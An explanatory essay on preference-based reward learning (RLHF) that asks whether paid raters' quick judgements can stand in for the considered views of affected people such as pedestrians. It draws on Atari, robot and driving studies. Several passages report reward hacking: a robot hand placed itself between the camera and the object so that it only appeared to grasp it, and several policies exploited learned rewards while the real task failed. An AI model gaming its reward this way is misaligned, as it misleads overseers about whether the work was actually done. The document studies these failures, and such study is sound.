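# Whether human preference ratings can stand in for the judgement of people affected by AI decisions

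## What a preference rating is and whose judgement it replaces

Preference-based reward learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Developers fit a scoring function to these judgements, then train the system to earn high scores. The method succeeded on video games and simulated robots and later became a standard step in building chatbots, where it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters are the people a developer pays or asks to judge the system's behaviour; research papers also call them annotators, labelers or evaluators. They are seldom the people affected by the system's decisions.

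In a hypothetical example, a rater compares two clips, each a few seconds long, of a simulated car passing a pedestrian on a road without a pavement. In clip A the car holds its speed and passes about a metre from her. In clip B it brakes hard and swings wide. The rater finds B jerky and chooses A. After a few dozen raters have made thousands of these comparisons, the developer has a car that passes pedestrians quickly and closely, and no pedestrians have been asked for their judgement.

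The woman in the clip is simulated, so there was nobody to ask. But real people will walk beside the roads where the trained car drives. They, the passenger and the cyclist behind are all affected people, meaning people whose interests a system's decisions affect, whether or not they use the system.

Real procedures come fairly close to this. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the self-driving company Waymo collected ratings for rare and difficult traffic situations, many of them involving pedestrians. Trained raters choose three possible paths for the car over the next five seconds and score each from 0 to 10. They start at ten and deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. Waymo built the score as a test, but the developers of one outside entry, Poutine, also used it as a training reward, and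 their model got the best result among the entries the paper describes in detail. The safety criterion covers near-misses, but no criterion covers how pedestrians feel as the car passes them.

### Why developers learn a reward from people

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, with a number as the only guide. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains it with a thermostat. At each step the program reads the room temperature and switches the heater on or off. It then receives a reward: 1 if the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random. Over many rounds it settles on something sensible, such as "on below 70, off otherwise". A rule of this kind, which picks an action for each situation, is a policy. In symbols, training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

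Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ),

where sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is the action, r is the reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Whatever the designer wanted has to get in through r.

Anyone can write down the reward function r for a thermostat. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as examples of tasks where this is hard. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures "clean" will often produce a robot that scores well but leaves the table dirty. Reward functions for driving are also hard to write. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight sanity checks for reward functions, applied them to published ones for self-driving cars, and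 found flaws in almost all of them.

A designer could instead demonstrate a task for the machine to imitate, but only if a person can perform it. Nobody can demonstrate the right gait for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't produce or define. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots. Neither poem is the correct answer, but most readers could say which they prefer.

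Developers ask raters which of two behaviours they prefer and fit a reward model to the answers. The reward model is a function that gives any behaviour a score, including behaviour that no rater has seen. Developers usually fit it using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option. In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, this cycle runs continuously. The policy acts, a person compares pairs of clips of its behaviour, the answers update the reward model, and the policy trains on the updated scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. This made the method practical, but it also meant that the reward model scored nearly all the behaviour in training without a person looking on.

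### Approval and considered judgement

A rater supplies approval, meaning a favourable rating at the moment of asking, sometimes after only a few seconds. The contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues read a description of one or two sentences, watched clips of one to two seconds, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. Waymo's raters work more slowly. They can move back and forth through a twenty-second scene and see what the other road users did next.

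Raters can approve of behaviour that doesn't achieve what they wanted. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object. Raters saw only a flat picture of the scene, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. The raters approved, but they would have withdrawn their approval if they had seen the scene from another angle.

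A considered judgement is one that a person would not easily take back. The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1999) to pick out the moral opinions that a theory of justice should have to fit. These are the opinions that people form under "conditions favorable to the exercise of the sense of justice". The person must have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to reach a correct decision. Rawls sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly or with little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other.

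Rawls's earlier *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) set a stricter test. The judge must be safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict and have no personal stake in it. The case must be a real conflict of interests, not a hypothetical one, and the judge must be able to imagine each interest in it as if it were their own. Before deciding, the judge must look carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have a fair chance to put their side. The judge must feel certain and must not be consciously applying an ethical theory. Finally, the judgement must be stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases the same way.

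The rater who clicked on clip A does well on one of these conditions, since she gains nothing whichever way the car passes. She does badly on most of the others, because the case is hypothetical, she has made no inquiry and she has heard from no pedestrian. She may not even want to get it right, since, as Casper and colleagues point out, raters are often paid by the item and so have a reason to hurry.

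A strict reading of Rawls would also exclude pedestrians' judgement, because they have a great deal at stake in how close cars come. That makes sense when looking for impartial principles of justice. It makes much less sense when trying to find out how a decision affects people, since their stake is what makes their view informative. Some philosophers also support loosening the condition. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) argue in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that screening out partial or unsure judgements at the start loses valuable ones, and that bias can be addressed later, during reflection. For affected people, then, the useful standard is what a person thinks when they know the facts, are not distracted and have had time to weigh reasons, whether or not they have a stake.

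Considered judgement is a modest standard, though most ratings don't meet it. It requires only that the ordinary excuses for error don't apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* notes that someone can have the ability, opportunity and desire to judge well and still be confidently and grossly wrong. Rawls himself expected people to revise some considered judgements after comparing them with general principles.

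### The chain of substitutions

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) describes the standard procedure in four steps: raters rank outputs, the developer combines the rankings, a reward model turns them into scores, and training pushes the system towards high scores. Because raters do the ranking, they have already replaced the affected people when the first step begins. The whole process moves from the affected person to the rater, from considered judgement to a quick answer, from many answers to one score, and from that score to the system's behaviour. One of these transitions can fail while another succeeds.

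Using a rater's judgement in place of an affected person's does little harm where nearly everyone would agree, for example that the car should not hit a pedestrian. It is riskier where the answer depends on a person's situation. A metre of clearance looks different to a rater at a desk than to someone at the roadside, or to someone who hears badly or is pushing a pram. More time and better instructions might help a conscientious rater imagine these situations, but would not give her the experience of being in them.

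A quick answer can misrepresent considered judgement even if the rater and the pedestrian are the same person. Someone who walks that road every day could still click A at the end of a long shift because B looked jerky. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers express no real preference, so researchers must settle whether they have measured preferences before they debate how to combine them.

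Combining raters' answers into one score is a separate problem, and it remains even if every answer is sincere and well thought out. The usual notation hides this problem by assuming a single human. Casper and colleagues write a rater's feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where x is the behaviour shown, ε is random noise and H is a human whose desires fit some reward function. With a few dozen raters, there is no such H. Suppose seven in ten mildly prefer the close pass and three find it frightening. A single score fitted to their choices will rank the close pass higher and count each frightened rater's answer no more than a mild preference. Finer answer scales don't necessarily help. Lambert describes an early chatbot project that let raters answer on eight levels of strength, then reduced each answer to a choice between the two options for training. For early language systems, *The History and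 Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) puts the agreement between reward models and humans at roughly 60 to 75%, where coin-flipping between two options would give 50%.

Training then adjusts the policy to score as highly as possible, which can lead it into situations that the ratings didn't cover. If all the rated clips showed daylight, the reward model's score for passing a pedestrian at dusk is a guess, but training uses it like any other score. With language models, developers commonly keep the policy close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty that grows as it drifts away. This limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't make the score more accurate.

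Because the links are independent, evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A developer who reports that a reward model predicts fresh ratings accurately has tested only the step from answers to score. That test doesn't show whether the raters had thought about their answers, or whether pedestrians would agree with them.

### Predicting a judgement and being entitled to act on it

Suppose the developer has a model that correctly predicts what pedestrians would say about each manoeuvre after full reflection. May the developer act on its predictions without asking the pedestrians?

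This question differs from whether the prediction is accurate, and more data will not answer it. If someone takes a ladder from a neighbour's unlocked shed, correctly believing that the neighbour would have lent it, the neighbour may still object. Coyne distinguishes three roles that a rater can play and finds a similar divide in how ratings give developers reasons. Some judgements count because of what the person says and how likely it is to be right, while others count because of who the person is. People whose judgements count in the second way have standing, which is a right to have a say in a decision because of who they are or how it affects them, regardless of how accurate they would be.

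The ability to predict people's views is separate from the standing to decide for them. A panel of road-safety researchers might predict pedestrians' considered views better than most pedestrians could report them, and still have no standing to decide on their behalf. Residents voting on traffic through their street have standing even if half of them have misread the proposal. For small, reversible or urgent choices, though, a good prediction may be all that anyone could reasonably ask for. Nobody expects a car to seek consent each time it chooses how hard to brake. Where prediction stops being enough is a moral and political question that measurements of accuracy can't settle.

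### Where the assumptions come from

Lambert and colleagues trace the idea that a person's preferences fit on a numerical scale from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing goods and evils by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's calculus of pleasures and pains, to the utility theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s. The theorem shows that a person whose choices among gambles obey a few rules of consistency chooses as if maximising the expected value of a number, called utility. Revealed preference theory, which Casper and colleagues name as the root of RLHF, added that an observer can infer people's goals from their choices. Statisticians contributed paired comparison, which recovers a scale from many either-or answers, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its now standard form in 1952. These tools came with the assumptions that preferences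 exist, that numbers can capture them, that they stay stable long enough to measure, and that one model can represent many people's preferences together. The utility theorem doesn't support the last assumption, because it concerns a single chooser. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) criticises the whole approach, citing four decades of research on choice blindness, in which people often fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped the option they picked. A less discussed assumption is that the person choosing lives with the result. Revealed preference theory infers a shopper's goals from purchases that she pays for and takes home, whereas a rater who prefers that a car pass close to a pedestrian is not the person at risk.

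## How comparisons of video clips become a reward in games

Christiano and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, gave preference-based reward learning its present form in 2017. Earlier researchers had trained machines on people's comparisons, but only on small problems, such as robots with four degrees of freedom. The 2017 team trained neural networks to play Atari video games and control simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom. Games were convenient for testing the method because the outcome of a game like Pong has no lasting effect on anyone, but this also limits how much the tests can reveal about the judgement of affected people.

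### The training loop

In Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent's paddle. The policy receives the last four frames of the screen and chooses a movement for its paddle. At first it moves at random. The software cuts 1.7-second clips from this play and shows them in pairs to a rater, who clicks on the better one. The reward model, here a small neural network that scores four frames at a time, learns to predict the clicks, and the policy trains on the model's scores. The software then shows the rater new clips.

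These activities run in parallel, so the policy keeps playing while the answers arrive. For the Atari games, 500 comparisons came from random play before training began. The rate of new comparisons then fell gradually and had halved after five million frames. The reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that old clips of poor play didn't outweigh the new ones.

The researchers kept the game's own score out of training. They blacked out the part of the screen that displays it, and in the racing game Enduro they also hid the speedometer, so that neither network could get a direct readout of how the game was going.

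With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what was happening, while with longer ones, the time per answer grew in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range. They asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because they found that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

### From answers to scores

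The reward model gives a score to each moment of a clip, and the clip's total is the sum. Write R_A and R_B for the totals of clips A and B. The Bradley-Terry model turns them into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

If the totals are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so P(A) = 7.39 / 10.11 = 0.731. The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so 102 and 101 would give the same result. In chess, the difference between two players' ratings likewise gives the odds that one beats the other.

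To account for misclicks, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. Half of those random answers are A, so the prediction becomes 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until its predictions match the recorded answers as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

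loss = − Σ [ μ_A ln P(A) + μ_B ln P(B) ],

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The two μ's record the answer: 1 and 0 if the rater chose A, 0 and 1 if she chose B. In the example, the pair adds −ln 0.708 = 0.35 to the loss if she chose A, and −ln 0.292 = 1.23 if she chose B. Training shifts the scores to bring the sum down, and a surprising answer shifts them more than an expected one.

The allowance for random answers matters most when the two clips' totals are far apart. If they differ by 10, a single wrong click adds about 3 to the loss, compared with 10 without the allowance, so one mistake has a limited effect on the scores. But the allowance covers only random mistakes. If raters consistently misread a certain kind of scene, the reward model learns their answers as preferences.

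Raters have two other buttons. "Tie" sets both μ's to one half, which makes the loss for that pair lowest when the totals are equal, so the reward model still learns from a tie. "Can't tell" removes the pair from the data, and the instructions asked contractors to use it only when they were truly confused. Discarding those pairs is reasonable, but the reward model then gets no training on the scenes that people found hardest to judge, even though it still scores them when the policy reaches them.

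A click also doesn't record how much better one clip was. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, point out that a choice between 10 points and 11 produces the same answer as a choice between 10 and 100. The reward model can learn the difference only if other comparisons happen to link the better and worse clips through clips of intermediate value. In the submarine game Seaquest, their policy kept shooting enemies and never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons didn't convey how much more valuable it was to bring up rescued divers.

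Adding up moments also ignores how a clip ends. Two Pong clips may contain the same hits, but one stops with the ball about to slip past the paddle. The contractors were told to judge only what they saw, which fits the formula, but people don't necessarily judge that way. *SP3O* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of the final moment affects real preferences, and it adds an estimate of how well the policy will do after the clip ends to each clip's total.

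### Choosing which clips to compare

Raters see only a small part of what the policy does, so the choice of clips matters. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resample of the raters' answers, and used the average of their scores as the reward. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed raters the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

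The networks disagree widely where the answers so far leave the reward uncertain. Their disagreement doesn't measure how much people disagree, because three networks fitted to the same hurried answers can agree about a scene that would divide players.

Christiano and colleagues found that, in some tasks, choosing pairs of clips for which the networks' predictions differed most worked less well than picking pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues dropped the method because it brought no improvement and slowed training down. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of what can go wrong. Two moves lead to a dead end and have very uncertain immediate rewards, while two others lead to a good outcome and have known immediate rewards. The networks' predictions differ for the dead-end moves, so the software selects those for comparison, although no good policy would make either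 of them.

Yang and colleagues instead pick pairs of clips by disagreement about long-run value. Fifteen people with gaming experience each made 50 comparisons per game, and the new method beat four others on all five Atari games tested. On Qbert it averaged 13,535 points, compared with 7,925 for a method that picks pairs by disagreement about reward. The new method also changes how the policy trains on the learned reward, so the better choice of pairs may not account for the whole gain.

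### What the raters achieved

Contractors did most of the rating in the 2017 experiments. For the Atari games, they first had to play for five minutes, then read a guide with a line or so on each game. According to the guide, the car in Enduro should pass as many others as it could and avoid being overtaken, while in BeamRider, a shooting game, hitting enemy ships was good and getting shot was very bad. The general rule was to "select the one in which better things happen". A task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 for computing.

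"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each Atari game. As a benchmark, the paper repeated the training with answers from a program that always chose the clip with more reward in the underlying task. It also trained policies directly on that reward.

Robots trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched those trained on the true reward. Human answers were at least half as efficient as synthetic ones, and were clearly better for Ant, a four-legged robot. The contractors' written instructions were to prefer clips in which Ant stood upright, and this taught the robot more effectively than the bonus for uprightness in the official reward.

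The Atari results were more mixed. On most games, policies trained on human answers did about as well as those trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the policy trained on human answers never got past the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human answers outscored one that the same algorithm had trained on the game's own points. A policy that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so it earns few points to learn from, but the raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. A different algorithm trained on points alone did about as well as the policy trained on human answers.

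All these human results come from one training run per task, while the other curves average three or five runs. Differences between single runs can easily be luck, so the failure on Qbert and the gain on Enduro deserve less weight than they usually get. One of the authors also did the rating for two of the robot tasks.

### Rater errors and loopholes in the reward

Ibarz and colleagues looked more closely at where human and synthetic answers differ. They first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert player, then collected up to 6,800 comparisons per game. Their contractors made mistakes in 5 to 10% of answers. To test the effect of such mistakes, they added errors to synthetic answers at various rates. Errors at the contractors' rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game in which points are rare.

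Some of the other differences weren't mistakes. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters marked down clips in which the character died, although dying costs no points, and the policy became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy sometimes did best by missing the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. Ibarz and colleagues treat these cases as misalignment between the reward model and the game. But disliking death is hardly an error from a player's point of view, and it counts as one here only because the researchers had already decided that the score was the goal.

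A learned reward can also fail when no rater has made a mistake. In one test, Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, using synthetic answers that all agreed with the game's score. On Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win them, and it repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, attributed this failure to unrated situations that the reward model scored too highly and the policy then learned to seek out.

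Ibarz and colleagues got a similar result when they froze reward models from successful runs and trained a new policy on each from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed. They found no lasting exploitation of the reward model as long as raters kept answering, because clips of the bad behaviour soon came up for comparison and raters could mark it down. That is encouraging, but it relies on mistakes doing no harm before raters correct them, as is the case in a game. Their contractors answered in batches about every six hours, and a system already in use among people might harm someone in that time.

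Testing the reward model on new comparisons doesn't reliably catch the problem either. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) fitted reward models to 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks. The models predicted new comparisons very well, but policies trained with those models as the reward did badly.

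| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success when trained on the reward model | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face. The reward model learned to give higher rewards the further the spoon moved in that direction, and the trained robot tended to carry it past the mouth and behind the patient's head. The reward model's accuracy on examples like those it had seen did not prevent this, because training drove the robot into situations unlike them.

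### What a game score can confirm

In the experiments with standard games, the goal was fixed before any rater saw a clip. It was the game's score, which the contractors' guide described in words and the researchers used to check the finished policy. The raters' job was to convey this goal to the machine through their answers. Doing so with few answers and little money was a real achievement, but the evidence that it worked would be just as strong if the goal were a bad one.

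Christiano and colleagues trained policies to play Enduro with two different goals. Under the ordinary guide, a clip of the car overtaking is good. In a second version, they wanted the car to keep level with the traffic, which makes the same clip bad. After about 1,300 comparisons, the second policy stayed almost exactly even with other cars for much of the time. The method can teach either style of driving, and the other cars in the game have no real drivers who could have an opinion about it.

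There is no score for keeping level, so the researchers judged the result themselves. They did the same for a simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, and for another that learned to move on one leg from 800. The same people therefore set the goal, rated the clips and assessed the outcome. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) compares the backflip with one from a reward formula that took two hours to write, and finds the formula's version much less elegant. That may be right, but the people who judged the two backflips had trained the one they preferred. The company also concedes that the method is only as good as the rater's sense of what looks correct, and mentions the robot hand that only seemed to grasp its object.

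The best reason to take the game results seriously is that the method could give affected people a reliable way to teach a machine a goal. If raters can teach a car to overtake or to keep level, pedestrians could teach it how to pass them. But this would require pedestrians to do the rating, or evidence that the raters answer as pedestrians would. It would also require a measure of success that the developer hadn't simply chosen. A single-player game can't provide any of this, because it has no affected people.

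### What later work on games has changed

Much of the later research did not use human raters. According to *PrefCLM* (2024), most studies use a scripted teacher, a program that computes its answers from a known reward, because this makes methods easier to compare. Those studies therefore contain no human judgement to examine. *PrefCLM* replaces the script with a group of language models, so its ratings don't come from people either.

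Some researchers have gone back to human raters and found that they do nearly as well as scripts. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies for seven simulated robot datasets averaged 75.5 with human raters and 78.6 with scripted ones. The gap was wider on one walking task, where the scores were 90.8 and 108.1.

*Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,000 comparisons for each of five Atari games from about 100 crowd workers with no background in the field. Policies trained on the crowd's answers scored higher than those trained on synthetic answers in all five games, though in three of them the difference was well within the noise. On Qbert, they averaged 11,302 points, compared with 8,171 for policies trained on synthetic answers and 11,013 for those trained on the true score. These policies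 learned from recorded play, so the result isn't directly comparable with the 2017 failure. Still, it suggests that people can judge Qbert from clips well enough to train a policy.

The crowd's success depended on training and screening. The researchers gave workers five examples with explanations, checked some of their answers against the researchers' own, and discarded work that fell below a set accuracy. In a trial on a simulated driving task, these steps raised agreement with the researchers to 98%. This approach is sensible for teaching a known goal, but it would be a poor way to find out what people think, because a worker with a different idea of good driving would look the same as a careless one.

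Other methods keep raters' views separate for longer. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) fits a separate reward model to each person's feedback and combines the models' predictions by voting. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) can detect a minority viewpoint from the pattern of answers. It also notes that datasets often don't record which rater gave which answer, which makes the minority much harder to find.

Researchers have also studied games in which a person has something at stake, a change that matters more for the question of affected people. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) had 241 people play Hanabi with AI partners. In this cooperative card game, players can't see their own cards and may exchange only limited hints. Pay rose with the score, so a bad partner cost the player money as well as spoiling the game. After playing, people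 rated each partner on teamwork.

The team's score only weakly predicted these ratings. The correlation was 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, and it fell to 0.20 when the researchers left out a bot that moved at random. People seemed to react strongly to moves that looked senseless. Among the other bots, ratings were about 9 points lower on a 35-point scale for each extra percentage point in how often a bot discarded a card it had enough information to identify as playable, although such discards were rare. The Atari experiments could not detect a gap like this between score and preference because they used the score as the measure of what people wanted.

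Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried to train for the partner's experience directly. They worked on Honor of Kings, a game between two teams of five, in which an AI teammate trained only to win may dominate play and leave its human partner with a poor game. They surveyed players about their goals, which included collecting resources and having more highlight moments. Then they trained the AI to maximise

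expected task reward + α × expected human reward,

where the human reward measures how far the player achieves those goals and α sets its weight. This simple sum had a flaw, because it credited the AI for things that the player would have managed anyway. The researchers therefore estimated how well the player would do beside the original AI, and rewarded the new one only for improving on that baseline.

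They tested the result with 30 experienced players, most of whom were satisfied and thought the new teammate gave them a better game. The people who had to play alongside the AI helped choose its goals and judged the outcome, which none of the Atari raters did. It was also an easy case, because the players and the AI were on the same team and nobody outside the match had anything to lose.

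## How preferences teach a simulated car to drive

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents a way to learn driving behaviour from people's comparisons. The method uses comparisons because people have trouble demonstrating some manoeuvres, including aggressive ones, and scoring how good a manoeuvre is. A driving style that suits the person making the comparisons can be bad for someone else, such as a cyclist whom the car overtakes.

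### A weighted sum of driving features

The Atari reward model was a neural network that worked from the screen. The driving reward is simpler. A designer lists features of a drive, such as speed or distance to other cars, and adds them up with weights:

R(path) = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is the amount of one feature in the path and each w is how much that feature counts. The designer chooses the features, and the rater's comparisons determine the weights. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, who built on the method, used seven features. Two described the car's position relative to the lane centre and the road edge. The others were its alignment with the road, distance to other cars, speed, keeping to the right-hand lane and not reversing.

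In an invented example, the weights apply to two features, progress and the gap to a pedestrian, each scored from 0 to 1. Path A is fast and passes close to the pedestrian, with values (1.0, 0.3), while path B is slower and leaves a wider gap, with values (0.6, 0.9). A passenger in a hurry might weight the features (1, 0.2), and a pedestrian might weight them (0.2, 1).

| Weights | Score of path A | Score of path B | Preferred path |
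|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger (1, 0.2) | 1.06 | 0.78 | A |
| Pedestrian (0.2, 1) | 0.50 | 1.02 | B |

The software doesn't know its rater's weights. It keeps a probability distribution over all the possible weights and updates it after each answer using Bayes' rule:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w).

The last term comes from the Bradley-Terry model with one extra number, β:

P(A | w) = exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)).

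The higher β is, the more reliably the rater picks the path that scores higher under their own weights. Suppose β is 5 and the only possible weights are the two sets in the table, each with a starting probability of 50%. A rater with the passenger's weights would choose A with probability 0.80, and one with the pedestrian's weights with probability 0.07. If the rater chooses A, the probability that they have the passenger's weights rises from 50% to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.07), or 92%. With a continuous range of weights over several features, the software needs many more answers.

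### Choosing the next question

Sadigh and colleagues wanted each question to remove as much of the distribution as possible. An answer removes a lot when many of the weights still in play made it unlikely. In the version that Basu, Singhal and Dragan set out, the volume that an answer removes is the average of 1 − P(answer | w) over the current belief. The software can't know the answer in advance, so it picks the question with the highest expected removal. For a choice between two paths, this works out at

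2p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the software currently gives to the answer "A". The expression is largest when p is one half.

For paths A and B in the example, p is 0.44 and the expected removal is 0.49. A question about two paths with values (1.0, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.2) would be nearly useless, because the first path is better on both features. Either set of weights predicts the same answer about 99% of the time, and the expected removal is 0.02. The software therefore selects A and B, on which the passenger and the pedestrian disagree. The method is good at finding manoeuvres where people's interests conflict, but it puts the question to one rater and treats the answer as evidence about which weights are correct.

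The formula also gives the highest possible score to a question that compares two identical paths, because every set of weights predicts that each path is equally likely to be chosen, which makes p one half. The answer would reveal nothing, so the software has to exclude such pairs.

Sadigh and colleagues' software constructed each pair of paths instead of choosing from recorded clips. The scenes included other moving vehicles, and the software made sure that a real car could physically follow each path. In simulated driving, this approach converged on the desired reward faster than both methods that chose questions without regard to what the answers would reveal and methods that didn't construct their own questions. Sadigh and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of questions needed. These results concern how efficiently the method recovers a driver's weights, and that efficiency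 would be the same if the driver were reckless.

The researchers then tried the method on real people, whose answers produced similar reward functions. The participants may have agreed about driving, or a short list of features may have been too coarse to express how they differed.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan added a second question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the choice. In tests on 20 simulated users with known weights, each asked up to 40 questions, the extra question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones. In a laboratory study, people also preferred the car trained this way to one trained on comparisons alone. During a pilot, the estimate of β was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 with the extra question, so people's choices seemed much more consistent when they also had to give a reason. Part of this difference may be due to the software,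 which for this version picked pairs that differed in only a few features and so were probably easier to compare.

### A feature that is missing from the list

The extra question lets raters explain a choice only in terms of the seven features already on the list, none of which measured the distance to a pedestrian.

Suppose two paths have the same progress and the same gap to the pedestrian, but on one of them the car drives through a puddle and soaks her. She prefers the dry path every time. The two paths have identical features, so their scores are equal whatever the weights, and each set of weights gives her answer a probability of one half. Updating on her answers with Bayes' rule therefore leaves the distribution over weights unchanged, and no number of comparisons can add the feature that the model lacks.

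The result can be worse if the missing feature tends to occur with a listed one. Puddles collect at the edge of the road, so the software may infer that she dislikes cars near the edge, and the trained car will then avoid the edge even in dry weather. A neural network doesn't need a fixed list, but it can only learn from what its inputs contain.

Knox and colleagues make a similar point about rewards that designers write by hand. Leaving an outcome out of a reward amounts to giving it no weight. A car rewarded for progress but not for passenger comfort may accelerate and brake harshly, because its score includes no penalty for discomfort.

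Collecting more answers doesn't resolve a conflict of interests either. If passengers and pedestrians answered the question about A and B in equal numbers, the best single set of weights would make the two paths score the same. Weights of (0.6, 0.4) give both paths 0.72, but they match neither group's preferences. This conflict arises on ordinary streets every day, though it is milder than those in the Moral Machine, an online survey about unavoidable crashes, or in surveys about cars that sacrifice their own passengers.

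### The same person as driver and passenger

Many researchers had assumed that the way people drive shows how they want to be driven as passengers, so they recorded how people drove and trained cars to do the same. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

In the first session, each student drove a 9.6-mile route with 14 driving tasks. In the second, they rode as passengers while the car performed some of those tasks in four styles: their own, an aggressive one, a defensive one and another student's. The researchers didn't tell them that one of the styles was theirs. In a pilot, some people had recognised their own driving from quirks of the simulator's brakes and steering, so the researchers smoothed the recordings, changed the scenery and shuffled the order. The students rated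 each style from 1 to 7 for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

The researchers also measured how defensive each style was by averaging features such as the distance to the car in front, the braking distance before a junction and the speed in turns. On this scale, most of the students fell between the aggressive and the defensive car.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and 9 of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one task. They also tended to believe that the style they preferred was theirs. On each task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% had misidentified their own style. The style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with their actual style. One student complained that a car "gave a lot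 of room", more than they would have given, but the driving was their own.

The preference for defensive driving was statistically significant on only two of the four test tasks. These were a lane change forced by a slow car while another car approached fast from behind, and a left turn after a traffic light. On a third task, several students who had driven more defensively than the defensive car still preferred that car's driving to their own.

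The study had only 15 participants, and its overall significance test (p = 0.012) overstates the evidence because it treats about 60 data points from them as independent. The simulator didn't move, which may have affected the students' sense of speed. They were also choosing the best of four driving styles, so the study doesn't show what they would have chosen from a wider range. Still, Basu and colleagues point out that the main result fits earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when someone else was in control.

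If that's right, moving from the driver's seat to the passenger's is enough to change how a person wants the car to drive, even on the same road. The study didn't test what people want as pedestrians, and its measures of defensiveness all concerned other cars or the car's own speed and braking. The results also support asking people to compare rides instead of copying how they drive, since most of these students would have demonstrated a style they didn't want as passengers.

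### Cars fitted to a driving style

*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* holds that the end user should decide what a robot optimises. That seems right for a vacuum cleaner, but in a car it would put the passenger's preferences ahead of those of everyone outside.

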